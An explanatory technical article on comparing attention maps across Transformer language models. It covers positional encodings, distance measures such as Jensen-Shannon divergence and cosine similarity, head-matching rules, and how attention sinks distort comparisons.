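# Comparing attention patterns across Transformers to test for a shared algorithm

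## What is being compared, and why?

A Transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, units called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. For any given input, the weights a head places on earlier tokens form a table called its attention map, which anyone with access to the model's internals can read. Attention maps are therefore a natural thing to compare when testing whether two Transformers that perform equally well on a task solve it in the same way.

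Transformers can perform similarly well on a task while using different algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) devised six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare the result with 1, 2, ..., 10. The other two look for duplicates by counting, since a list of ten numbers with no repeats must use all ten values. Sun and Toneva hard-coded each procedure as a Transformer and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 models reached at least 96% accuracy, so accuracy can't be used to tell which models sort and which count. Finding a shared algorithm can also save work, because if a small model and a large one share an algorithm, a researcher can learn about both by analyzing the small one.

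### From queries and keys to an attention map

Take the four tokens "the cat chased it" and a single head. The head multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key (multiply the entries pairwise, then add) is a score, and the score determines how much the first token draws from the second. Suppose the query of "it" is (3, 1), and the keys of the four tokens are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The scores are then 0, 3, 1 and 0. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and sum to 1. Here they come to 0.04, 0.81, 0.11 and 0.04, and "it" draws mostly from "cat". (Standard implementations first divide the scores by the square root of the vectors' length, a step this example leaves out.)

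Decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right, add a restriction called the causal mask: a token can draw only from itself and from tokens before it. With queries of (0, 0) for "cat" and (1, 0) for "chased", the whole attention map looks like this, one row per query token:

| | the | cat | chased | it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| **cat** | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – |
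| **chased** | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | – |
| **it** | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The map determines which tokens a head takes information from, but not what information it copies. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the head's work in three steps. The head computes a value vector for each token, adds these vectors together weighted by the row, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix. If "cat" has the value (10, 0), "chased" has (0, 10) and the other two tokens have (0, 0), the weighted sum for "it" is (8.1, 1.1). The output matrix turns this pair into a longer vector, which the head adds to the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer adds its output to. The paper stresses that the choice of source tokens is entirely separable from these steps, so two heads with identical maps can add quite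 different information to the stream.

A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and its own map, and adds up what they write.

### Five ways to supply token order

The dot product itself contains no information about a token's position. Li (2026) explains in the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* that, without a mask or positional information, shuffling the input tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way. Designers therefore supply the order separately, through a method called positional encoding. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) compared five options in decoder-only models that were otherwise alike, each with about 107 million weights.

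With absolute embeddings, the model adds a vector for the position (1, 2, 3 and so on) to each token's vector before the first layer. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned these position vectors as a table, which has no entries beyond its fixed length, while the original Transformer computed them from sines and cosines.

The relative bias introduced by the T5 model adds a learned number to each attention score, depending on the distance between the two tokens, without changing the token vectors. Each short distance has its own number, while longer distances are grouped into increasingly wide bins that each share one. In the original T5, all distances of 128 tokens or more share the same number.

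ALiBi also acts on the attention scores, but it subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between tokens, at a fixed rate for each head. In a layer of eight heads, the rate halves from one head to the next, from 1/2 to 1/256, so some heads favor recent tokens much more strongly than others.

Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its token's position before the head takes their dot product. The absolute angles cancel in that product, leaving only the difference between the two positions, so most authors classify Rotary as a relative encoding.

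NoPE, short for "no positional encoding", uses the dot product alone. The causal mask still provides information about order, because the first token in the table above can attend to one token and the fourth can attend to four, and the model can learn to use that difference.

The choice of position encoding directly changes the attention map. If the example head has an ALiBi penalty of 1/2 per token of distance, the scores for "it" change from 0, 3, 1, 0 to −1.5, 2, 0.5, 0, and the row becomes 0.02, 0.72, 0.16, 0.10, with the same queries and keys. T5's bias would shift the scores in a similar way, by amounts that the model learns. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls rotary encoding multiplicative, because the effect of distance on a score depends on the content of the two tokens, whereas T5 and ALiBi add the same amount at a given distance whatever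 the tokens are. We can't predict from this alone what a trained model will do, since training also adjusts the queries and keys and may undo part of the difference.

Large released models also use these variants. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) call relative encodings the industry standard in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*. They also describe a shift among large models that combine local layers, which use a short window of recent text or a decaying memory, with global layers, which use the whole text. In these models, the global layers increasingly have no positional encoding. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka's catalogue of model designs, lists an 816-billion-parameter model that Meta released in October 2026 with Rotary in its 46 local layers and no positional encoding in its 16 global ones. It also lists models from November 2026 with a learned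 relative bias. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has no explicit positional encoding in any layer. Raschka describes it in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* as the first frontier-level model built that way.

Findings about small NoPE models may not hold for these mixed designs, because the local layers provide position information in another way. Dawes and colleagues explain this with a simplified case in which each token averages equally over the tokens it can see. With a 64-token window, neighbouring tokens share 63 of the tokens they average, and tokens 64 or more apart share none. The similarity of two tokens' vectors therefore reflects the distance between them, which a later global layer can detect. In a pure NoPE model, each token averages over the entire preceding text. A thousand tokens in, two tokens ten places apart share 99% of what they average,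 so the similarity of their vectors carries almost no information about distance.

### Why not compare the weights?

Comparing two models' weights directly, by subtracting one set from the other, fails as a test for a shared algorithm because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. A layer adds its heads' outputs together, so a layer of twelve heads can have them in any of 479,001,600 orders without changing the sum. Nothing makes two training runs with different random seeds arrive at the same order, so head 3 in one run may compute what head 9 computes in the other.

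*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) describes a family of such changes. The hidden units of a feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes every token separately, can be reordered just as heads can. Within a head, the changes can go beyond reordering. If every query in the example is doubled and every key is halved, "it" and "cat" still score 3, now as the dot product of (6, 2) and (0.5, 0). More generally, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix M leaves the scores unchanged if the keys are multiplied by the inverse transpose of M, although position encodings such as Rotary restrict the choice of M. The value and output matrices can be changed in a similar way without affecting the head's output.

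Hidden vectors are also hard to compare across training runs. As Elhage and colleagues observe, the residual stream has no privileged set of axes. Rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Entry 17 of a token's vector in one run therefore has no particular relation to entry 17 in another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that Transformers of the same architecture, trained from different seeds, compute the same function up to such a rotation. The symmetry guarantees that a rotated copy of a model would behave identically, but experiments are needed to test whether two independently trained models are rotated copies of each other.

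Researchers can try to undo these differences before comparing models. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) aligns two independently trained models with one rotation for the residual stream and a reordering of units and heads in every layer. Li and Shen let both models learn their own transformations. They could then blend the weights of 160-million-parameter language models in any proportion with almost no rise in prediction error on a standard text collection. But such an alignment is an estimate, and a poor one can make similar models look different.

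Attention maps avoid most of this trouble because their rows and columns are the tokens of the input. If two models tokenize the same sentence in the same way, the cell that shows how much "it" attends to "cat" refers to the same thing in both. None of the changes described above alters the cells. Rotating the residual stream leaves the scores unchanged, and reordering the heads only reorders whole maps. The comparison still requires deciding which heads to pair. A common method is to pair each head with its best match, the head in the other model whose map is closest to it. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) uses this method to compare repeated trainings of a small language model.

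### Behaviour, algorithm and implementation

"In the same way" can mean several things. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed describing information-processing systems at three levels, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to language models. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the steps. The paper uses flight as an example. All birds obey the same aerodynamics, but some species mainly flap and others soar.

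The loosest way two Transformers can be the same is in input-output behaviour, meaning they give the same answers to the same inputs. This sameness is always relative to a set of inputs. For example, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with different positional encodings on problems of up to 20 items. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on new problems of those lengths, but their accuracy differed on problems of up to 40. The strictest kind of sameness is in implementation, with the same weights in the same places, which two separate runs practically never show. Between these is sameness of algorithm, which is the sequence of intermediate quantities a model computes and how it combines them. Reordering the heads changes only the implementation, but replacing a sorting procedure with a counting one changes the algorithm, even if every answer stays the same.

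Whether two programs use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description keeps. For example, a program that sorts upward and one that sorts downward can count as one algorithm or two. Sun and Toneva argue that defining algorithms without choosing a level of detail leads to pathological definitions of equivalence, and they prefer to speak of "interpretations" at a stated level. They also point to earlier work showing that algorithms and circuits (sets of model components that carry out a task together) have a many-to-many relationship. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion over whether networks converge on universal solutions to comparisons that mix levels. For modular addition (clock arithmetic), it finds that circuits earlier analysts had described as different implement a single abstract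 procedure.

An attention map belongs partly to the algorithmic level and partly to the implementation level. It records an intermediate quantity, which is the kind of thing an algorithm specifies. But it belongs to one head, and how a model divides its work among heads is a matter of implementation.

### Two directions of the inference

Kazemnejad and colleagues hypothesize that if NoPE works by an algorithm similar to that of another encoding, the two models' attention patterns should be similar. Readers want to infer in the other direction, from similar attention to the same algorithm. Kazemnejad and colleagues move towards that inference, with some hedging, when they conclude from the closeness of NoPE's attention patterns to those of T5's relative bias that the two represent position in a similar way.

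Two Transformers can have the same attention patterns without running the same algorithm. An even spread of weight over a list of numbers can be used to compute their average or to find what share of them are odd, depending on what the value-output path copies. Different attention patterns imply different algorithms only to the extent that the same algorithm always produces the same patterns. It may not, for instance when one model splits between two heads a job that the other gives to one.

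Similar attention may still be evidence of a shared algorithm. The strength of that evidence depends on how often models with different algorithms would look just as similar. As an invented example, suppose a researcher starts at even odds that two models share an algorithm, and that 90% of pairs with the same algorithm pass some test of similar attention. If 10% of pairs with different algorithms also pass, a pass raises the probability of a shared algorithm to 90%. If 60% of them pass, the probability rises only to 60%. A researcher can't get this pass rate from the distance between two attention maps. Estimating it requires pairs of models whose algorithms are known to differ, such as Sun and Toneva's sorters and counters.

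## How is the distance between attention maps measured?

A row distance compares how two heads spread a single token's attention. Averaging or adding these distances over all the rows gives a distance between two heads, and combining the head distances gives a distance between two layers or two models. Researchers choose a method at each step, and the same two models can look almost identical or very different depending on their choices.

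### Three ways to compare two heads

Suppose one head's row for a token is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and another head's row for the same token is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). Both heads give the middle token the same weight, but the first head puts most of its weight on the first token and the second head puts most of its weight on the third.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JSD, compares each row with the average of the two. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. For rows p and q with average m = (p + q)/2:

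KL(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ)

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

In the example, m is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The first row's divergence from m is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4), or 0.565 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.365. The second row is the first one reversed, so its divergence is the same, and the JSD is 0.365 bits. Identical rows have a JSD of 0, and rows with no tokens in common have a JSD of 1 bit. Kazemnejad and colleagues compare two heads by averaging the JSD over all the query tokens in the text.

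The squared Frobenius distance subtracts one map from the other cell by cell, squares the differences and adds them up:

‖A − B‖² = Σ (Aₜₛ − Bₜₛ)²

Here t is the query token and s is the token it draws from. The example rows give 0.36 + 0 + 0.36 = 0.72, and the largest possible value for a row is 2. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) use this measure in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* on small Transformers trained on bracket sequences. They sum the row values without averaging, so the largest possible total grows with the length of the text.

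Cosine similarity treats each map as one long list of numbers, with the rows written end to end. It divides the dot product of the two lists by the product of their lengths (a list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squares):

cos(A, B) = Σ AₜₛBₜₛ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

For the example rows, the cosine is 0.18/0.54, or 0.33. A value of 1 means the maps are identical and 0 means they don't overlap, so subtracting the cosine from 1 gives a distance. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* computes the cosine for each prompt and then averages over the prompts.

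### What each measure weights and misses

The three measures can rank the same pairs of rows in different orders. The table adds two pairs to the worked example. In the "sharp" pair, one head puts all its weight on one token and the other puts all its weight on a different token. In the "broad" pair, one head spreads its weight evenly over the first 50 of 100 tokens and the other over the last 50.

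| | Worked example | Sharp pair | Broad pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSD (bits) | 0.365 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared distance | 0.72 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The squared distance depends mostly on large individual weights. The two broad rows have no tokens in common, yet their squared distance is an eighteenth of that between the worked rows, because each of the hundred differences is only 0.02. Heads that attend broadly will therefore tend to look alike on this measure, even if they attend to different tokens.

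Cosine similarity avoids this problem for a single row, but not when the rows are joined into one long vector. A sharp row has a squared length of 1, while each broad row in the table has a squared length of 0.02, so the sharp row counts fifty times as much. If two heads have identical attention on one sharp row but attend to entirely different positions on one broad row, their cosine similarity over the two rows is 0.98, although their average JSD is 0.5 bits, half the maximum.

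JSD weights each query token equally, since every row contributes between 0 and 1 however sharp or broad it is. But it is insensitive to changes in small weights. If one head gives a token 0.001 of its attention and another gives it 0.01, with the rest going to a single other token, the JSD is only 0.003 bits despite the tenfold difference.

In a causal model, part of the agreement is also automatic. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row is the same in every map. On a five-token prompt, this row alone guarantees a cosine of at least 0.2 between any two heads. The JSD for this row is always zero, which lowers the average JSD across rows.

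None of the three measures depends on how far apart two tokens are in the text. If one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the one before that, the JSD between their rows is 1 bit, the same as if the second head always attended to the start of a long document. This matters when comparing positional encodings, because two heads could do similar jobs at slightly different distances and still get the worst possible score.

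### One name, several formulas

Published JSD figures aren't always comparable, because researchers use the name for several quantities. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the worked example comes to 0.253 and the maximum is 0.69. *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (2021) uses JSD for the Jensen-Shannon *distance*, which is the square root of the divergence and would be 0.60 for the worked example in base 2.

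Taking the square root before averaging over rows can also change which heads look closest. Suppose one pair of heads has a divergence of 0.4 on each of two rows, and another pair has 0.9 and 0. The first pair is closer by average divergence (0.40 against 0.45), but the second is closer by average distance (0.47 against 0.63).

*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for "J-S divergence" that is actually a symmetrised KL divergence. It compares the two rows with each other instead of comparing each with their average. It gives 1.68 bits for the worked example and has no upper limit. If one head divides its attention equally between two tokens and another gives nearly all of its attention to the first, the result keeps growing as the second token's share in that other head approaches zero, while the true JSD levels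 off at 0.31 bits.

### Comparing ratios instead of amounts

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, propose the Aitchison distance, a measure from the statistics of proportions that depends on the ratios between weights. It is the straight-line distance between two rows after each weight is replaced by its logarithm minus the row's average logarithm. For the worked example, it is 2.75.

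One of their examples has rows of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.90, 0.02, 0.08). Both heads give 90% of their attention to the same token but split the rest in opposite ways, 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. The cosine is 0.996 and the JSD is 0.028 bits, so the heads look nearly identical by either measure. The Aitchison distance, however, is 1.96, over two-thirds of its value for the worked example. Such rows are common in trained language models, where the dominant token is often an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives much of a head's attention regardless of content.

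Papamichalis and Ruane prove that the Aitchison distance, unlike JSD, cosine and Euclidean distance, stays the same when both heads add the same numbers to their attention scores. This makes it useful for comparing positional encodings, because ALiBi adds such numbers. If both heads in the worked example apply ALiBi's steepest penalty, 1/2 per token of distance, for a query at the third token, their JSD falls from 0.365 to 0.330 bits, while their Aitchison distance remains 2.75. So by JSD, two training runs of an ALiBi model may look more alike than two runs of a NoPE model only because the ALiBi runs share a built-in penalty, even if the learned parts of their scores differ just as much.

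The drawback of the Aitchison distance is that very small weights can count heavily. A change from 0.00001 to 0.0001 contributes as much as one from 0.01 to 0.1, although it usually has far less effect on what the head copies. The distance also can't be computed when a weight is zero, so Papamichalis and Ruane compare only tokens that both heads can see and replace any remaining zeros with a tiny positive number. They present the distance as a way to measure relative attention and don't claim that Transformers compute with log-ratios.

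### From heads to layers

A layer usually has many heads, so comparing two layers produces a whole table of distances. An invented example shows how much depends on the way a researcher reduces this table to one number. Two models, A and B, each have a layer with three heads, and both read "the cat chased it". Only the row for "it" counts. Heads A1 and B1 spread their attention evenly over the four tokens. A2 attends only to "the", A3 only to "cat", B2 only to "chased" and B3 only to "it". The JSDs in bits are:

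| | B1 (even) | B2 ("chased") | B3 ("it") |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1 (even)** | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **A2 ("the")** | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| **A3 ("cat")** | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |

Kazemnejad and colleagues use the minimum distance over all pairs of heads in the layer. Here it is 0 because A1 and B1 agree perfectly, even though the other two heads in each model have nothing in common. With twelve heads per layer, the minimum uses only one of 144 distances. A small minimum shows only that the two layers have at least one similar pair of heads, and that pair might do something generic, such as spreading attention evenly. A large minimum is more informative, since it means no head in one layer resembles any head in the other.

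The minimum also depends on whether researchers take it for each input or after averaging over inputs. Kazemnejad and colleagues' formula applies to a single input, so the closest pair of heads can change from one input to the next. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* averages over all the prompts before choosing a match, so two heads have to behave alike across the whole set.

That paper pairs each head with its best match and averages over the layer:

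D(A, B) = (1/H) Σₕ min_g d(Aₕ, B_g)

H is the number of heads in A's layer. In the example, the three best-match distances are 0, 0.55 and 0.55, which average 0.37. B1 is the best match for all three of A's heads. An evenly spread row overlaps with every other row, so it's a tolerable match even for heads that are unrelated to each other. Replacing B2 and B3 with any heads that aren't closer matches wouldn't change A's score.

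Best matching can also give a different distance in each direction. If B contains a copy of every head in A plus some heads unlike any of A's, the distance from A to B is zero while the distance from B to A is positive. Computing both directions would reveal this, as would reporting how many different heads served as matches. In a variant of the method, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* allows a match from any layer of the other model. This can't lower the similarity, because each head is compared with more candidates.

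One-to-one assignment matches each head only once, using the pairing with the smallest average distance. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possible one. In the example, the best pairing matches A1 with B1 and leaves the other two pairs at a distance of 1 each, for an average of 0.67.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* argues that best matching makes the Hungarian algorithm unnecessary because the result of best matching doesn't depend on the order of the heads. The result is indeed independent of order, but the Hungarian algorithm's one-to-one assignment also prevents a single head from being matched to several others. Whether that restriction is useful depends on the research question. Suppose model A has two identical heads that attend to the previous token, while model B has one such head and another that contributes nothing. One-to-one assignment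 counts A's extra copy as a difference between the models. If the question is whether the models share an algorithm, the extra copy may be a detail of implementation, and best matching in both directions may be the fairer test.

For layers with equal numbers of heads, the minimum distance is never larger than the average of best matches, which is never larger than the one-to-one average. A study that reports only the minimum therefore uses the measure most favourable of the three to finding similarity.

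### Averaging the heads first

A researcher can avoid pairing heads by averaging all the maps in a layer and comparing the averages. Gao and colleagues do this for LLaMA models and versions of them trained to follow instructions. They compare corresponding layers when the models have the same number of layers, and corresponding quarters of the layers when they don't.

In the invented example, model A's average row is (0.42, 0.42, 0.08, 0.08) and model B's is (0.08, 0.08, 0.42, 0.42). The JSD between them is 0.35 bits, about half the one-to-one figure. With equal numbers of heads, averaging first can never give a larger JSD than one-to-one assignment, because mixing rows can only preserve or hide differences. It can hide them completely. If A's two heads put all their attention on different tokens, and both of B's heads divide their attention equally between those tokens, the averages are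 identical even though each of A's heads is 0.31 bits from each of B's.

Averaged attention can agree closely across unrelated language models. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) compared 67 open models from 38 families on 850 documents. It averaged attention over both heads and query tokens, giving each model a single profile of how much attention each part of a document received. It also weighted the attention by the size of the vector that each head writes from the token, and removed the average effect of position. A model's profile had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the other models' consensus on the same document, compared with 0.02 for their consensus on a different document.

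The agreement is specific to the text, but it doesn't require the models to work the same way. Maiorca and colleagues also measured how strongly each token influences the outputs of Mamba and RWKV-4, which have no attention mechanism. These influences matched the Transformers' attention profiles about as well as a Transformer's own influences did. A close match between head-averaged maps may therefore show little more than that both models have learned which words in a text matter.

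Maiorca and colleagues also kept the heads separate and summed the weighted attention over tokens to find each head's share of the total. After they grouped heads into ten bands of depth, the correlation between models of different architectures was only 0.37, compared with 0.99 between two halves of the document set within the same model. The drop from 0.87 to 0.37 shows that models with similar overall attention can distribute it differently among their heads. It doesn't measure how much individual maps disagree, because this second profile leaves out which tokens each head attends to.

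Other ways of combining heads show a sharper difference between model families. *SmallKV* (2025), which uses a small model to reduce the memory a larger one needs, compared the attention each token accumulates across all heads. The cosine similarity was 0.96 between two Qwen2 models of different sizes, but only 0.69 between a Qwen2 model and a Llama model. *IAM* (2025), a related method that reuses a small model's attention maps in a larger one, paired the most similar maps. Their average cosine similarity was 0.954 within the Qwen2 family and 0.568 between different families. The cross-family comparison involved different tokenizers, so the method first had to align the tokens the two models shared. The drop may come partly from this alignment and partly from the models themselves.

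### How the early studies did it

Most of these choices date from work on an earlier generation of language models. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, studied BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions at once. They computed the JSD between every pair of its 144 heads, summed over all the tokens in their data, and used these distances to draw a two-dimensional map of the heads. Heads from the same layer tended to lie close together. Because they compared heads within one model, they didn't need a rule for combining them.

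"What Does BERT Look At?" also introduced a way to convert attention between tokens into attention between words, which later studies adopted. If the tokenizer splits "chased" into "chas" and "ed", the attention *to* the word is the sum of the attention to the two pieces, and the attention *from* the word is the average of their two rows. Each row still sums to 1, and models with different tokenizers produce maps of the same size for the same sentence.

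Wu, Belinkov and colleagues extended the comparison to different models, including BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020). They compared heads with three measures: the Frobenius norm of the difference between two maps, the correlation between rows, and JSD. For each head in a layer, they took the score of its best match in another layer, then averaged these scores over heads, much as *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* does.

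They also tried a way to compare whole layers without pairing heads. In a layer of twelve heads, every pair of words has twelve attention weights, one from each head. Wu and colleagues arranged these in a table with a row for each word pair and a column for each head. They compared the tables of two layers with several methods, including centered kernel alignment (CKA). After subtracting each column's average, CKA computes

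‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

for tables X and Y. The result is the same if the columns of either table change places, and even if a rotation mixes them together. CKA can therefore recognize some cases in which two models divide the same attention differently among their heads.

Best matching with JSD gave higher similarities between different models than CKA did. Wu and colleagues concluded that different models contain pairs of heads that behave alike, although their full sets of heads differ. This is plausible, but part of the difference in scores may come from the methods. Best matching compares each head only with the most similar head in the other model, while CKA compares all the heads at once, and the two scores are on different scales.

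### Learning what to compare

All these measures use a formula fixed in advance. Another approach is to train a neural network on many attention maps and let it learn which features to represent. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, did this for StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. They treated each map as a grayscale image of 256 by 256 tokens and cut it into square patches. They then hid half the patches and trained a network, called a masked autoencoder, to fill them in from the rest. To succeed, the network has to learn the regularities of attention maps, such as diagonal lines and vertical stripes.

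Before training, Katzy and colleagues replaced each attention weight with its logarithm, because a few tokens receive most of the attention and would otherwise have dominated the training. When they left this step out, the network filled the hidden patches with corrupted patterns. They trained one autoencoder on 72 million maps for each of three StarCoder2 models, with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, and then tested every autoencoder on maps from all three. The table gives the average reconstruction error in thousandths:

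| Autoencoder trained on | Tested on 3B | Tested on 7B | Tested on 15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3B** | 7.07 | 7.78 | 9.53 |
| **7B** | 7.55 | 7.17 | 9.29 |
| **15B** | 9.57 | 10.05 | 7.59 |

An autoencoder that had never seen a model's maps made errors 7% to 40% larger than the one trained on them. Katzy and colleagues call this increase minor because the differences are often smaller than the standard deviation, about 0.002 to 0.004. The three models therefore produce maps with broadly similar shapes. But they belong to one family, and the test included no unrelated models to show how much the error rises when maps differ. A low error also doesn't mean that any head in one model has a counterpart in another. An autoencoder could reconstruct two models' maps equally well if both models used diagonals and stripes, but in different layers and for different purposes.

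The autoencoder can also turn each map into a list of 512 numbers, and maps with similar lists form clusters. Katzy and colleagues found maps in the same cluster whose diagonal lines differed in position and strength. A cell-by-cell measure would treat such shifts as large differences. But similar square patterns of different sizes fell into separate clusters. Katzy and colleagues also clustered each head's maps separately, so their clusters don't directly match heads across models. A researcher could get a distance between models by passing both sets of maps through the same autoencoder and comparing the lists, using any of the rules for combining heads.

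A learned comparison depends on the task used to train it. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) trained an image classifier on maps derived from the attention of several language models. All the maps of a given text had the same label, whichever model produced them, so the classifier learned to recognize texts and ignore differences between models. In several settings it was more than 90% accurate. This is further evidence that a text can be recognized from different models' attention, but a classifier trained this way can't show whether two models process the text by the same algorithm, because its labels identify texts, not algorithms.

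## How are distances made comparable across layers and models?

A distance of 0.1 bits between two heads can be close to the maximum in one layer but small in another. The range of possible distances depends on the length of the text, the number of head pairs searched and how the layer spreads its attention. Researchers deal with this partly by choosing which layers to compare, and partly by comparing each distance with one that is easier to interpret, such as the distance between two training runs of the same model.

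### Text length, head count and spread

Gao and colleagues sum the divergences of all the rows, so their totals grow with the length of the text, as Wen and colleagues' totals do.

Averaging over rows solves that problem but leaves the effect of the causal mask. Because the first row is the same in every map, the average JSD can't exceed 0.8 bits on a five-token text, while it can reach 0.98 on a fifty-token text. The next few rows also tend to have low JSDs because they cover few tokens. For two rows drawn uniformly at random from all possible rows, the expected JSD is 0.15 bits over two tokens and approaches 0.28 bits as the number of tokens grows.

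This may explain part of a result in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, which cut the same twenty prompts to lengths between 5 and 50 words. The similarity between training runs fell sharply as the prompts got longer, which the paper attributes to more varied interactions between tokens. But the cosine similarity that the first row guarantees also falls, from about 0.2 to about 0.02, so the measured similarity would decline somewhat even if the heads agreed equally well on all the later rows. The simplest precaution is to give both models the same texts and compare similar lengths, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did by sampling from each range of lengths.

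The number of heads matters because a search through more pairs is more likely to find a close one by chance. Suppose the distances between unrelated heads are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 bits, and the pairs are independent. A single pair is 0.40 bits apart on average. The smallest distance averages 0.08 bits for two layers of three heads (9 pairs) and 0.006 bits for two layers of twelve (144 pairs). Real pairs aren't independent, since each head belongs to many of them, so the actual effect is smaller. But a minimum distance from a layer of eight heads still isn't directly comparable with one from a layer of sixteen.

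Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analyze the same problem for the vectors that layers produce. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest similarity. Gröger and colleagues show that searching M pairs of unrelated layers can raise the expected score by up to an amount proportional to √(log M). This upper limit is about a quarter higher for two 48-layer models (2,304 pairs) than for two 12-layer models (144 pairs).

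The spread of attention also limits how far apart two heads can be. If two heads each divide their attention evenly over 75 of 100 tokens, they must have at least 50 tokens in common, so their JSD can't exceed 0.33 bits. Two heads that each attend to a single token can be a full bit apart. A layer of broad heads therefore tends to have smaller distances than a layer of sharp ones, even if its heads are no better matched.

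### Attention sinks

The attention weights in a row must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend to some token. Many heads attend to an attention sink, usually the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines a sink as a token that receives much attention but contributes little. It reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token is frequently the most attended token in 98% of heads. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that activates when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the beginning-of-text marker, which leaves the other tokens' vectors nearly unchanged.

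A shared sink makes two heads look alike. Suppose a new first token receives 0.8 of the attention in both rows of the earlier worked example, and the other weights shrink proportionally to sum to 0.2. The rows (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) become (0.80, 0.14, 0.04, 0.02) and (0.80, 0.02, 0.04, 0.14). Within each row, the relative weights on the last three tokens are unchanged, but the cosine similarity between the rows rises from 0.33 to 0.98 and their JSD falls from 0.365 to 0.073 bits.

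The fall in JSD follows a simple rule, which Papamichalis and Ruane prove. If both heads give the sink a share s of their attention, then

JSD(whole rows) = (1 − s) × JSD(rows without the sink)

With a sink share of 0.8, the JSD can't exceed 0.2 bits, however much the heads disagree about everything else.

The sink's share of attention can vary greatly between layers. In SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, Papamichalis and Ruane found sink shares of 0.01 to 0.15 in the first twelve layers and 0.68 to 0.92 in the rest. By their rule, the maximum JSD would be at least 0.85 bits in the early layers but between 0.08 and 0.32 bits in the later ones. The distance between two runs of such a model could therefore drop sharply after layer twelve, even if the heads still differed just as much in how they divided their remaining attention among the other tokens.

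Sinks also affect comparisons between models of different sizes. In the Pythia family, whose models share the same training data, the average sink share rose from 0.08 at 70 million parameters to 0.64 at 1.4 billion. Two large models could have a smaller JSD than two small ones simply because their sinks are stronger.

A common remedy is to drop the sink's column and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, but this can change which of two rows is closer to a third. Papamichalis and Ruane compare the row (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) with two others. One is (0.90, 0.02, 0.08), from the earlier example, which has the same sink share but the opposite split of the remaining weight. The other is (0.70, 0.24, 0.06), which has a smaller sink share but the same 4-to-1 split. With the sink included, the row with the opposite split is closer, at 0.028 bits against 0.047. With the sink removed, its distance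 rises to 0.278 bits, while the distance to the row with the same split falls to 0.

They then tested how often this happens in ten trained models, taking 50,000 sets of three heads from each and checking which of two heads was closer to the third. Removing the sink changed the answer in 17% to 47% of cases, depending on the model and the measure. The rates were highest in two Llama models, where the answers with and without the sink agreed only slightly more often than chance.

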